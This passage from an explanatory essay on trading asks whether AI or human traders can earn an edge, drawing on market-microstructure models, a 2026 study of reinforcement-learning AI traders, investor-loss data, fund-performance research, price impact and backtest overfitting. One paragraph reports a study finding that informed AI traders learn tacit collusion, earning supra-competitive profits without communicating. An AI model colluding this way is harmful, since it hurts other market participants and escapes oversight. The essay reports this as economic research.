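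If noise trading doubles, the price impact halves, the insider trades twice as much and his expected profit doubles to $10,000. The final price is as accurate as before, because the extra insider trading exactly offsets the extra noise. If the insider can instead spread his purchases over many rounds, his knowledge enters the price gradually, and the price fully reflects it by the end. Price impact limits even the insider's profits, and it also prevents a skilled fund from growing without limit.

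### Why the other side agrees to trade

In both models the uninformed lose on average, and they trade only because the modeller assumes they have reasons other than profit. In *Information trade and common knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) removed those reasons by assuming that earlier trading had already distributed risks as well as possible, so nobody needs to sell for cash or to reduce risk. Traders then receive private information. They agree on how to interpret each piece of evidence, they are not risk-loving, and it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the proposed trade, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Milgrom and Stokey proved that under these conditions private information creates no reason to trade. People may still accept trades that leave them no better off, but if they strictly dislike risk they won't trade at all.

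They illustrate the theorem with a bet. Suppose Anna wins a dollar from Ben if a share rises and pays him a dollar if it falls. The evidence can take five forms, with these probabilities:

| Evidence | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Anna can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Ben can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The evidence is 3, so Anna knows it is 3 or 4 and works out that the share has a two-thirds chance of rising. Ben knows it is 2 or 3 and works out a two-thirds chance of a fall. Both would like to bet.

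Now suppose each thinks about why the other accepts. If the evidence were 1, Ben would know the odds were against him and refuse. So if Anna has narrowed the evidence to 1 or 2 and Ben accepts, it must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben should refuse whenever he has narrowed it to 4 or 5. Anna, who knows it is 3 or 4, can then conclude from Ben's acceptance that it is 3. In that case the share is as likely to rise as to fall, so she refuses if she dislikes risk at all. The economist Milton Harris named the result the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian who would not join any club that would have him as a member.

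One round of such reasoning isn't enough to stop the bet. If Anna assumes that Ben follows only his own evidence, she expects him to accept whether it is 3 or 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance and bets.

In Milgrom and Stokey's model, the arrival of private information can change prices, and the change can reveal all of that information, even though nobody trades. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, objects that if all traders can calculate the equilibrium price, the theory doesn't explain how information gets into prices. The objection is fair, and so is Grossman and Stiglitz's point that nobody would pay for information that could not earn them anything. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem is more useful as a list of assumptions, at least one of which must fail before trade can happen.

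Several of its conditions fail in real markets. People sell shares to buy houses, and companies use currency contracts to protect themselves against changes in exchange rates. Glosten and Milgrom's model depends on such customers, because without them the dealer would set a spread too wide for anyone to trade. People also disagree about what the same evidence means, and many don't ask why someone is willing to take the other side.

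An AI that trades only to make money should expect a profit only if the people it trades with have other needs, such as buying a house or reducing exchange-rate risk, or if they reason less well than it does. Their willingness to trade may also mean that they know more than it does.

### An AI that learns only from prices

In July 2026 Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein, Zigang Li and Liyan Yang presented *The Limits of AI Trading*, which models AI traders facing this problem. In the model, a single asset pays a new random amount, v, in every round. Each human trader sees a private signal equal to v plus her own error, while the AI traders see only the price. Noise traders place random orders, as in Kyle's model, but each human and each AI is too small to move the price alone. Trading costs rise with the square of the order's size, which keeps orders finite.

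Some of the human traders are "cursed" investors, who use their own signals correctly but ignore what they could learn from the price about other people's signals. Anna and Ben do much the same when they bet only on their own evidence. The other human traders are strategic. A level-1 investor thinks the other strategic investors behave like cursed ones, a level-2 investor thinks they are at level 1, and so on. An investor at level infinity, the limit of this sequence, is fully rational.

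The AIs know nothing about what drives the asset's value. Each tries out rules that set how much to buy or sell at every price, keeps a running score of the profit from each rule, and picks rules with high scores more often. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Provided the AIs keep exploring and their own trades don't disturb prices too much, Dou and colleagues prove that all of them end up with the same rule, on average. It is the rule that a fully rational person without private information would choose:

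order = (expected value given the price − price) ÷ trading cost

Suppose that when an asset's price was $1 above its average, the asset turned out to be worth $1.20 above its average. The price moves too little, so the AI buys when the price is high. If the asset had turned out to be worth only 80 cents above its average, the AI would sell instead. The AI can therefore make money without any information about the asset, as long as prices are wrong in a consistent way.

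That profit shrinks when many AIs follow the rule. If every human is cursed, the model's equations imply that each AI's profit is proportional to

(humans ÷ (humans + AIs))²

A lone AI earns the full profit. When there are as many AIs as humans, each AI earns a quarter of that, and when there are nine times as many, each earns a hundredth. Profits shrink because each AI's purchases remove part of the pricing error that all of them learned to exploit. Dou and colleagues prove more generally that profit per AI falls to zero as the number of AIs grows.

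The paper's other theorems compare the AIs with particular kinds of human investors. A fully rational human always earns more than the AI. A cursed investor, who makes an obvious mistake, also earns more if noise trading is heavy enough, because prices then contain too little information for the AI to use. When noise trading is light, the AI earns more than the cursed investor only if private signals are moderately precise. If signals are very precise, the cursed investor knows more than the price reveals, and if they are very poor, little information reaches the price.

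The paper's illustrations use a mix of 30% cursed, 30% strategic and 40% AI traders. The standard deviation of noise traders' orders is measured on a scale where the standard deviation of the asset's value is 1.

| Noise trading | AI against a fully rational human | AI against a cursed human |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | AI earns less | AI earns less |
| Below 0.15 | AI earns less | AI earns more, but only if signals are neither very precise nor very poor |

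Between 0.15 and 0.3 these theorems don't settle whether the AI or the cursed investor does better.

The result about fully rational humans follows almost directly from the assumption that the AI has no private signal. A fully rational human sees the price and also has a signal, so she can do whatever the AI does and improve on it. The AI's losses to cursed investors in noisy markets also depend on this assumption. Dou and colleagues gave the AI no private signal in order to separate skill at learning from access to information, so their theorems can't show that humans would beat an AI with good information of its own. Real traders may also fall short of full rationality.

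The crowding result probably applies more widely. A language model can use news and company filings as well as prices. But if thousands of traders ask the same model the same questions, they will tend to place the same orders, and each will get a worse price.

In an earlier theoretical study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) gave AI traders private signals and reached a very different result. They found that informed reinforcement-learning AIs can earn more than competition would normally allow. Without any agreement or communication, the AIs learn to trade cautiously so that they don't give away what they know. These AIs start with valuable information, so the result doesn't suggest that traders without any can profit.

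### What individual traders lose

The best evidence on how amateurs fare comes from markets where researchers can see every trade. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses the complete trading history of all investors in Taiwan. Trading reduced the return on individuals' combined portfolio by 3.8 percentage points a year, and their losses came to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP. Institutions gained 1.5 percentage points a year from their trading.

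The study covers 1995 to 1999 and breaks down the individuals' loss of 3.8 percentage points a year. Commissions made up 32% of it and transaction taxes 34%, together about 2.5 points. Another 27%, or about one point, came from buying shares that then did worse than the ones they had sold. The remaining 7% came from moving money into and out of the market at bad times. Without commissions and taxes, individuals would still have lost more than a point a year, mostly to institutions that chose better.

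Virtually all of the individuals' trading losses came from aggressive orders, those priced to trade at once. This fits the dealer model, in which customers who insist on trading immediately pay more because other customers are better informed. The speed of the market may matter too. In 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange stopped matching orders in batches every few seconds and began matching them continuously. Aldridge cites a 2026 study by Lee and co-authors, who found that share prices of small and medium-sized companies became more accurate after the change. They also found that faster traders took more of the gains and that individuals trading shares in smaller companies lost more.

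Frequent traders do worse still. *Day trading for a living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2020) followed everyone who began day trading in Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. These contracts gain or lose with the index but require only a small deposit, so gains and losses are large relative to the money put down. LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?* gives the number of beginners as 19,646, and BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job* reports that 1,551 of them kept going for at least 300 trading days. Of those 1,551, 97% lost money after costs, about 17 (1.1%) earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and about eight earned more than a bank teller.

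The most successful of the more than 1,500 traders averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. About one in fifty traders with no edge would average at least that much over 300 days by luck. Among so many traders, one such record is weak evidence of skill.

Finance Magnates, a trade publication, reported that roughly 30% of people who traded for only one day made a profit, compared with 3% of those who traded for more than 300 days. Part of the gap may be because people who lose on their first day are more likely to stop. A trader with a small expected loss each day also becomes less likely to be ahead the longer they trade. Chague and colleagues found no evidence that traders learned with practice.

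Leverage is hard to separate from the other causes because it multiplies their effects. Costs that are small relative to the value of the contracts can use up a trader's deposit, as in the fifty-fold bets that Levine described.

The largest sample comes from India. The Securities and Exchange Board of India, the country's market regulator, reported in July 2025 that 91% of individuals who traded share futures and options lost money in the year to March 2025. Their combined net losses were about 1.06 trillion rupees, roughly $12 billion, up 41% from the year before.

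An earlier SEBI study, from September 2024, found that individuals lost more than 1.8 trillion rupees over the three years to March 2024. About 0.5 trillion of that went on brokerage, exchange fees, taxes and other transaction costs. They lost the rest, more than two-thirds, to other traders. Transaction costs were a smaller share of losses than in Taiwan.

SEBI also found that in the year to March 2024, individuals and some smaller groups lost about 610 billion rupees before costs, while firms trading with their own money gained about 330 billion and foreign investors gained about 280 billion. More than 95% of the profits of both the firms and the foreign investors came from algorithmic trading.

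## What skilled funds earn and why they cannot grow without limit

Fund managers have lower trading costs and better data than the amateurs in Taiwan, Brazil and India, and they do research for a living, so their results are a better guide to what a capable newcomer could earn. Sharpe's arithmetic means that they can't all beat the market, but it doesn't show how many do or how much money they do it with.

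### The record after fees

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500, regularly counts how many actively managed funds do worse than an index of similar shares. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds holding large American companies lagged the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. In 2025 the figure was 79%. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) reports that in 25 years of scorecards, there were only three years in which most of these funds beat the index.

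Results mostly look worse over longer periods. *Most stock-picking pros underperformed in 2025's market rollercoaster* (Ro, 2026) gives S&P's figures for three, five and 20 years, and *SPIVA® Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) gives the ten-year figure.

| Period | Active large-company funds that lagged the S&P 500, after fees |
|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 67% |
| 2025 | 79% |
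| Three years to December 2025 | 67% |
| Five years | 89% |
| Ten years | 86% |
| Twenty years | 93% |

S&P counts a fund that closes or merges as one that lagged. Otherwise failed funds would drop out of the record, and the survivors would look better than a typical fund. Over 20 years, most of the shortfall among the large-company funds Ganti examined came from funds that no longer exist. Some closed after a few bad years, and a few may have been ahead of the index when they merged, so the 93% doesn't mean nine managers in ten trailed for two decades.

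The scorecard also gives a tiny fund as much weight as a huge one. In 2025 the average "core" fund, which invests in large companies without favouring fast-growing or cheap ones, returned 14.3%, and most core funds lagged the S&P 500's 17.9%. But the average dollar in those funds returned 19.7%. The gap between the two averages was unusually large, the widest since 2008.

Fees explain only part of the shortfall. Over ten years, 86% of large-company funds lagged their index after fees and 78% before, though S&P had before-fee figures for fewer funds. Managers did better with small, fast-growing companies, where 66% of funds lagged after fees but only 44% before. Most of these managers therefore chose shares well enough to beat their index, but many charged fees that exceeded the extra return.

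S&P earns money by licensing its indexes to passive funds, so it has an interest in this result. Morningstar (2026), which rates both active and passive funds, reaches much the same conclusion in a separate comparison of about 9,200 funds that uses actual passive funds as the benchmark. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports a ten-year failure rate of 75% for active funds. Only 5% of active funds investing in large, fast-growing companies survived the decade and beat their passive rivals.

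If the winners were skilled, they should keep winning. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, found that 4.5% of the large-company funds ranked in the top half in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Winners did repeat over a shorter period, as 49% of the top half of 2023 stayed there in both of the next two years, compared with 25% expected by chance.

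Changes in which stocks are popular probably explain much of this. When S&P ranked large-company funds over the three years to December 2022 and again over the three years to December 2025, only 6% of the first period's top quarter were in the top quarter again, while 49% of the bottom quarter had moved into the top quarter. A manager who always holds fast-growing technology companies can rank low in one period and high in the next without any change in skill. Bond funds were steadier. Among those that lend to riskier companies, 47% of the top quarter over one five-year period stayed there for the next. That might reflect skill, but it might also reflect lower fees or a consistent willingness to take more risk.

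### Telling skill from luck

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tried to find out how many managers have any skill. From 1984 to 2006, they studied funds that invest mainly in American shares, about 1,300 at a time. For each fund, they worked out a mixture of passive investments with the same exposure to the market, to small companies, to cheap companies and, in one version, to shares that had recently risen. The fund's excess return is what it earned beyond what that mixture earned.

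After expenses, the average dollar in these funds earned between 0.8% and 1.0% a year less than the passive mixture. Before expenses, the difference was between −0.05% and +0.13%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The funds' combined portfolio was so close to the whole market that the market's return explained 99% of the monthly variation in its return.

An average of zero could still hide good managers whose gains offset the losses of bad ones. The difficulty is that among a thousand funds, some will have splendid records by chance. The economist John Cochrane explains in his teaching notes how to allow for this: the ups and downs of a fund's returns over time show how much luck can contribute to its average. Suppose a fund without skill typically misses its benchmark by 5 percentage points in a year, in either direction. Over 20 years, luck alone gives its average excess return a standard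 deviation of

5% ÷ √20 ≈ 1.1%

Out of 1,000 such funds, about 23 would beat the benchmark by more than 2.2 points a year. If many more than 23 do, some of them have skill.

Fama and French made this comparison with 10,000 simulations, in which the funds' returns varied as they really had but every fund's true excess return was zero. After costs, the real funds mostly did worse than the simulated ones, and they concluded that the true excess return was negative for most if not all funds. Before expenses, the real results were more spread out at both ends than the simulated ones, so some managers were better than chance and some were worse. The data fitted a standard deviation in true skill of about 1.25% a year, which means only about one fund in 44 would have a true excess return above 2.5% a year before expenses. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* reports that Fama and French expect a portfolio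 of low-cost index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that Fama and French's simulations can miss skill even when some funds earn large returns for their risk. They also found that an earlier method detects skill where there is none. The number of skilled managers is therefore less certain than Fama and French thought. The flaw in the simulations doesn't affect their averages, which come straight from the funds' returns.

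### Skill measured in dollars

All these studies measure percentages, which can be misleading when a good fund attracts more money. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, point out that a manager who earns an excess return of 1% on $10 billion takes $100 million out of the market, while one who earns 10% on $1 million takes only $100,000. They therefore measure skill as

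value added = excess return before fees × size of the fund

Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund shows the difference between percentage returns and dollars earned. In his first five years, his excess return before fees was 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, it was 0.2% a month on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. His skill nearly disappeared when measured by percentages, but his excess return in dollars rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

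Berk and van Binsbergen compared American funds with the index funds that Vanguard was selling at the time. The average fund added about $3.2 million in value a year, and differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years, which is hard to explain by luck. Investors also seemed to recognise skill, because a fund's total fees, which depend mostly on its size, predicted its future value added better than its past value added did.

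Only about half of the $3.2 million average came from choosing shares and timing purchases. The rest came from diversification, meaning that the funds gave investors a mixture of assets that would have cost more to assemble from index funds. CXO Advisory, which summarises research for investors, gives the average as $270,000 a month and the median as minus $20,000, in year-2000 dollars. More than half of the funds therefore took no money from the market, and a minority of skilled funds accounted for the total.

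Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained in 2004 why investors in skilled funds might still see no excess return. Suppose a manager can earn 5% a year above the benchmark on her first dollars, and this excess return falls by one percentage point for every $100 million she manages. She charges 1%. As long as the fund holds less than $400 million, investors can expect to beat the benchmark after fees, so they send her more. At $400 million her excess return is 1% before fees and nothing after them, so they stop adding money. If a better manager can earn 7% on his first dollars, with the same fee and the same rate of decline, his fund grows to $600 million. Both funds now have the same percentage returns, so the difference in skill shows only in their size and in the fees the managers collect, which are $6 million a year for him and $4 million for her.

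The manager can also avoid making worse trades as her fund grows. In this example, the first manager earns the most from the market, $6.25 million a year, by actively trading $250 million at an excess return of 2.5%. She can put any further money into an index fund and still charge her fee on it. With $625 million under management, she again earns an excess return of 1% before fees on the whole fund. If she charged 2%, investors would stop adding money at about $312 million, and she would collect the same $6.25 million.

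Berk and van Binsbergen's evidence fits the 2004 model. Investors' average excess return after fees was +0.03% a month with funds weighted equally and −0.01% with funds weighted by size, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. Fama and French say their results contradict most of the model's predictions about returns, because they found that investors lost about as much as the funds charged. Some of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Fama and French used theoretical portfolios that cost nothing to hold, while Berk and van Binsbergen used Vanguard funds, which charged fees. Neither pair found that the average investor gained from paying a manager.

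A trader who manages only her own money would keep what she made from trading. But her returns would also shrink as her account grew, and she would have to be one of the minority who make anything.

### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private funds for rich people and institutions. They can sell short and borrow heavily, and they typically charge a yearly fee plus a share of profits, often 20%. In *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (2020), Itzhak Ben-David, Justin Birru and Andrea Rossi found that over 22 years, investors received 36 cents of every dollar their money earned above the cash rate, and managers took the rest in fees.

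The 20% fee on profits came to about 50% of investors' overall gains in practice, because funds take a share of gains but not of losses. Suppose an investor's money gains $20 million in one hedge fund and loses $15 million in another. She is $5 million better off before fees, but owes the first manager $4 million, or 80% of her overall gain. The second fund must usually make up its loss before it can charge for profits again, which would lower her fees in later years, but often the fund closes or she withdraws her money before it recovers.

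So hedge funds as a group did earn more than cash, though the 36 cents are not adjusted for the risks they took. Their contracts favored the managers.

### Medallion

James Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, runs the Medallion fund, the strongest counterexample to these averages. Gregory Zuckerman's biography of Simons, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), reports that from 1988 to 2018 the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees. Its trading profits came to more than $100 billion. Renaissance does not publish these figures. The economist Bradford Cornell analysed them in 2020 and found no losing year and a Sharpe ratio of about 2.

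Luck can't plausibly explain this. With a Sharpe ratio of 2 over 31 years, the average return is 2 × √31 ≈ 11 standard errors above the cash rate. The luckiest of a million unskilled funds would probably be about five above it. Exposure to the stock market can't explain it either, since Cornell found that the fund's beta was negative. Medallion's record is good evidence that some heavily traded markets have pricing errors that a sufficiently good trader can exploit for decades.

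Each error is tiny. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who later helped to run the firm, as saying that its trades were right only 50.75% of the time. If every trade were an even bet of $1, the average gain would be 1.5 cents. Over 10,000 independent trades, the expected profit would be $150 with a standard deviation of $100, so a loss would still be possible. Over a million trades, the expected profit would be $15,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, so a loss would be extremely unlikely. Someone with the same forecasts but trading costs of 2 cents per trade would lose half a cent per trade on average, and would almost certainly lose money over a million trades.

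Medallion also borrowed heavily. In 2014 a US Senate investigation described option contracts that let the fund hold positions worth up to about 20 times what it had put in. If its positions averaged ten times its capital, a 66% annual return on its capital would be a return of less than 7% on the positions.

Renaissance had a long head start in data. In the 1980s the firm sent someone to copy interest-rate histories by hand at a Federal Reserve office, and bought magnetic tapes of commodity prices going back decades. It kept records of price movements within the day when most rivals used only closing prices. It has since collected decades of evidence on how its own orders move prices, which nobody else can buy. A newcomer who reasoned better than Renaissance's mathematicians would still lack those records.

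Yet even Medallion has not been able to grow. Renaissance stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993, had bought out the remaining ones by about 2005, and has kept the fund at roughly $10 billion by paying out profits. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. The payouts are strong evidence that the firm's own researchers expected additional money to earn much less than 66%.

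Outside investors can buy other Renaissance funds, which have many of the same resources as Medallion but hold shares for longer and have managed tens of billions of dollars. In 2020, according to press reports, Medallion gained about 76% for the firm's employees, while the main outside fund lost about 19% and another lost about 32%. The S&P 500 returned 18%. The gap was narrower in 2024, when Medallion reportedly gained about 30%, the main outside fund about 23% and the other about 16%, against 25% for the S&P 500. The outside funds take less market risk than an index fund, so their 2024 results may have included some excess return.

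### Why bigger orders earn less

Medallion's limit is its capacity, the amount of money a strategy can take before price impact uses up its profit. In Kyle's model every additional share moves the price by the same amount. Real orders behave differently. Their impact grows roughly with the square root of their size, a pattern that researchers have found in shares, futures and even Bitcoin, and that traders call the square-root law:

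price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

An order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The extra cost per share roughly doubles, and the buyer pays it on four times as many shares, so the total extra cost rises about eightfold.

In one explanation, a dealer sells the trader all the shares she wants and must then buy them back from other people. The bigger her order, the longer this takes him, and the price can move against him in the meantime. Random price movements grow with the square root of time, so he asks for compensation that grows in the same way. Economists still disagree about whether this explanation is right, but funds use the formula regardless.

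Suppose that a share has a daily volatility of 2% and that $100 million of it changes hands every day. A trader has an edge of 0.5% per round trip, so that before costs she can expect to gain 0.5% on whatever she buys and later sells. If she trades a fraction f of the daily volume, buying costs her 2% × √f and selling costs the same. Her expected profit is

$100 million × f × (0.5% − 4% × √f)

| Order | Share of daily volume | Price impact, both ways | Expected profit |
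|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | $46 |
| $250,000 | 0.25% | 0.20% | $750 |
| $694,000 | 0.69% | 0.33% | $1,160 |
| $1,000,000 | 1.00% | 0.40% | $1,000 |
| $1,560,000 | 1.56% | 0.50% | $0 |
| $4,000,000 | 4.00% | 0.80% | −$12,000 |

With $10,000 she barely notices price impact, and the bid-ask spread matters more. Her profit is highest when she trades about 0.7% of the daily volume, where price impact uses up two-thirds of her edge. At about 1.6% she breaks even, and beyond that she loses money even though her forecasts are still correct.

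More generally, the most she can expect from one trade is

daily volume × edge³ ÷ (27 × daily volatility²)

Her best profit grows with the cube of her edge, because a better forecast earns more on each dollar and also justifies a larger order. If her edge doubled to 1%, her best profit would rise eightfold, to about $9,260. If her account doubled instead, any money beyond $694,000 would add nothing to her profit. The real numbers vary, because the formula leaves out a constant that differs somewhat between markets, and prices partly recover after an order ends. But a trader with a fixed edge in one share will always reach a size beyond which more money adds no profit.

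A fund can grow by trading more shares, finding new edges unrelated to the first, or holding each position for longer. A manager who expects a share to rise 5% over three months can buy it gradually and spread the cost of buying and selling once over a larger gain. But she must then forecast three months ahead, where she may have no edge, and she makes only four such bets a year in each share. Renaissance's funds for outside investors face this problem.

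### What 2% a day would require

People on internet forums sometimes speak of earning 2% a day, which sounds modest. There are about 252 trading days in a year, and

$10,000 × 1.02²⁵² ≈ $1.5 million

After two years the account would hold $216 million, and after three years about $32 billion.

Suppose the trader makes one trade a day, with an edge of 0.5%, in the share from the previous example. Her expected profit is at most about $1,160 a day, and if her account grows 2% a day, she reaches that limit after 89 trading days. To keep earning 2% a day, she then needs more such shares, each with the same edge every day. The table shows how many, assuming she can borrow whatever the trades require.

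| Trading days | Account | Profit needed that day | Trades needed, at $1,160 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $200 | fewer than 1 |
| 89 | $58,000 | $1,160 | 1 |
| 252 | $1.5 million | $29,000 | 25 |
| 504 | $216 million | $4.3 million | 3,700 |
| 756 | $32 billion | $635 million | 550,000 |

The United States has only a few thousand sizable listed companies, and most of them trade much less than $100 million a day. She would run out of shares to trade before the end of the second year. If she didn't, her profits would reach $160 billion a year by the end of the third, more than Medallion earned in 31 years.

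Even with a much larger edge of 2% on every trade, the most she could expect to earn from one stock would be about $74,000 a day, and her trades would have to make up 11% of its volume. To earn 2% on the last day of the third year, she would still need about 8,600 such stocks. So even a trader who can really earn 2% a day on $10,000 can't do it for long. Her account might grow very quickly to a few million dollars and slowly after that.

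### Published strategies decay

In practice an edge shrinks as other traders find it, rather than staying at 0.5% as the example assumed. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They collected 97 patterns that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns, and compared the profits from each during the years the original paper had studied, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication.

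Profits were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 0.60% a month in the original data would have earned about 0.44% and then 0.25%. Traders had not yet read the papers before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that could be due to researchers picking patterns that had looked good by chance. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

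Returns fell more after publication for the patterns that had looked most profitable. Returns held up better for patterns concentrated in shares that are risky and expensive to trade, where fewer people exploit them. So trading costs often cancel the returns that survive publication, as with the anomaly strategies that earned 0.30% a month before costs and nothing afterwards.

Traders who follow the same published pattern end up holding the same shares, and in August 2007 several quant funds lost heavily together when some of them sold. An AI can read every paper on share returns in a day, but its competitors' researchers have read them too, and the strategies that still work best are probably the ones nobody has written about.

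### The race for speed

Some trading advantages last only microseconds. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, used about nine weeks of London Stock Exchange records from 2015 to identify races to trade first and measure what winning them is worth. For a share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, a race took place about once a minute and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in those shares.

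An average race was worth a little under £2. The races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain, and the three researchers estimated about $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide. The worldwide total is less than the $6.6 billion that Medallion would make from a 66% return on $10 billion. Six firms won more than four-fifths of the races.

The winners of these races had to spend a lot to be fast enough. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Within a few years, firms using microwave links were faster still. Everybody in these races already knows which way the price will move, so a better forecast doesn't help a trader whose order arrives second.

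High-speed trading firms can make money very consistently. When Virtu Financial, a market maker, prepared to sell shares to the public in 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Its profit for 2013 was about $182 million. But a market maker's profit is limited by how many people want to trade and how much they will pay to trade immediately.

Larger trading firms earn much more than the speed races could provide. Jane Street reported net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion for 2024. It earns this as a market maker in many countries and kinds of asset, with billions of dollars of its own capital and thousands of staff. Part of that revenue is payment for holding positions that can fall in value, and it reportedly lost $15 billion on such positions in July 2026.

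## Not knowing whether an edge is real or how much to bet on it

Medallion's 31 years of profits leave little doubt that the fund has an edge. A new trader has only a few months of results and perhaps a backtest, a simulation of how her strategy would have done on past data. She must use these to decide whether she has an edge and how much to bet on it.

### How long a record has to be

Statisticians judge an average by its t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error. A trader with no edge gets a t-statistic above 2 only about once in 44 tries, so many people take a record seriously once it passes 2. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, show how this relates to the Sharpe ratio. With yearly figures,

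t-statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years of results)

If luck is neutral, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 therefore takes about 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and one with a ratio of 2 takes about a year. Luck is as likely to hurt as to help, so a skilled trader has only an even chance of reaching that threshold by then, and she needs about twice as long for an 80% chance.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of passing 2 | Years for an 80% chance |
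|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

To measure skill rather than market exposure, she should apply the formula to her excess return and the volatility that remains after removing the market's movements. Take the trader who earned 12% on a share with a beta of 1 in a year when the market earned 10%, an excess return of 2%. If the share's volatility is 20% and the market's is 16%, the remaining volatility is √(20² − 16²) = 12%. Even if she can earn that excess return every year, the ratio is only 2 ÷ 12, and her t-statistic would take 144 years to reach 2.

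Measured Sharpe ratios are imprecise even for the whole market. R/Finance's *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio*, a set of conference slides, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.64 based on American share returns from 2011 to 2020. The usual formulas also assume that returns follow a bell curve and that one month's return is unrelated to the next. Lo (2002) warned in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to get a yearly one can be misleading when monthly returns are related. In real markets, large movements come in clusters, and extreme returns are more common than a bell curve implies. López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much these features change the margin of error in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails*.

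### Many small bets

A trader can shorten the wait by making more bets. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold proposed what he called the fundamental law of active management, which *Active Risk and Information Ratio* restates as

information ratio = information coefficient × √(independent bets per year)

The information coefficient is the correlation between a trader's forecasts and what then happens. When each bet wins or loses the same amount, the coefficient is twice the win rate minus one, so a trader who is right 55% of the time has a coefficient of 0.1. Her expected t-statistic reaches 2 after (2 ÷ 0.1)² = 400 independent bets, however long they take.

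| Win rate | Independent bets needed | Time needed at one bet per trading day |
|---|---|---|
| 50.75% | 17,800 | 71 years |
| 51% | 10,000 | 40 years |
| 55% | 400 | 19 months |
| 60% | 100 | 5 months |

Robert Mercer's 50.75% win rate would be almost undetectable in someone who traded once a day, but a firm that makes thousands of trades a day can detect it within weeks or less.

However, the bets must be independent. Someone who buys 500 shares one morning because she expects the economy to grow has made close to one bet. A trader's skill can also vary from month to month across all her forecasts at once, and then adding more shares stops helping. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* therefore proposes dividing the average information coefficient by its standard deviation to get the information ratio. Suppose a trader forecasts 1,000 shares every month with an average coefficient of 0.03.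 Under Grinold's law, her yearly information ratio is 0.03 × √12,000 ≈ 3.3. If the coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.06, the paper's formula gives a monthly ratio of 0.5 and a yearly ratio of about 1.7.

Each extra bet also adds trading costs. On a share that moves 1% a day, even a 55% win rate earns only 0.1% per bet on average before costs, half the spread in the first example. Large, heavily traded shares have much narrower spreads, but professionals also watch their prices most closely.

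### The best of many backtests

A trader can test her strategy on past prices without waiting for new results, but how far she can trust the backtest depends on how she chose what to test. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a dishonest manager who emails stock market forecasts to a long list of people, say 10,240. Each month he predicts a rise to half of them and a fall to the other half, then keeps writing only to those who got the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and may be willing to give him their savings.

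A trader can fool herself in the same way by trying many rules on the same prices and keeping the best one. Statisticians call this overfitting. The measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √years. If she tries N independent worthless strategies, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the best will on average show a ratio of

(1 ÷ √years) × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

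where γ ≈ 0.577, e ≈ 2.718 and Z(q) is the number that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability q. For 1,000 strategies the bracket is about 3.25. With five years of data, the best of them therefore shows a Sharpe ratio of about 3.25 ÷ √5 ≈ 1.45, although none of them has any edge.

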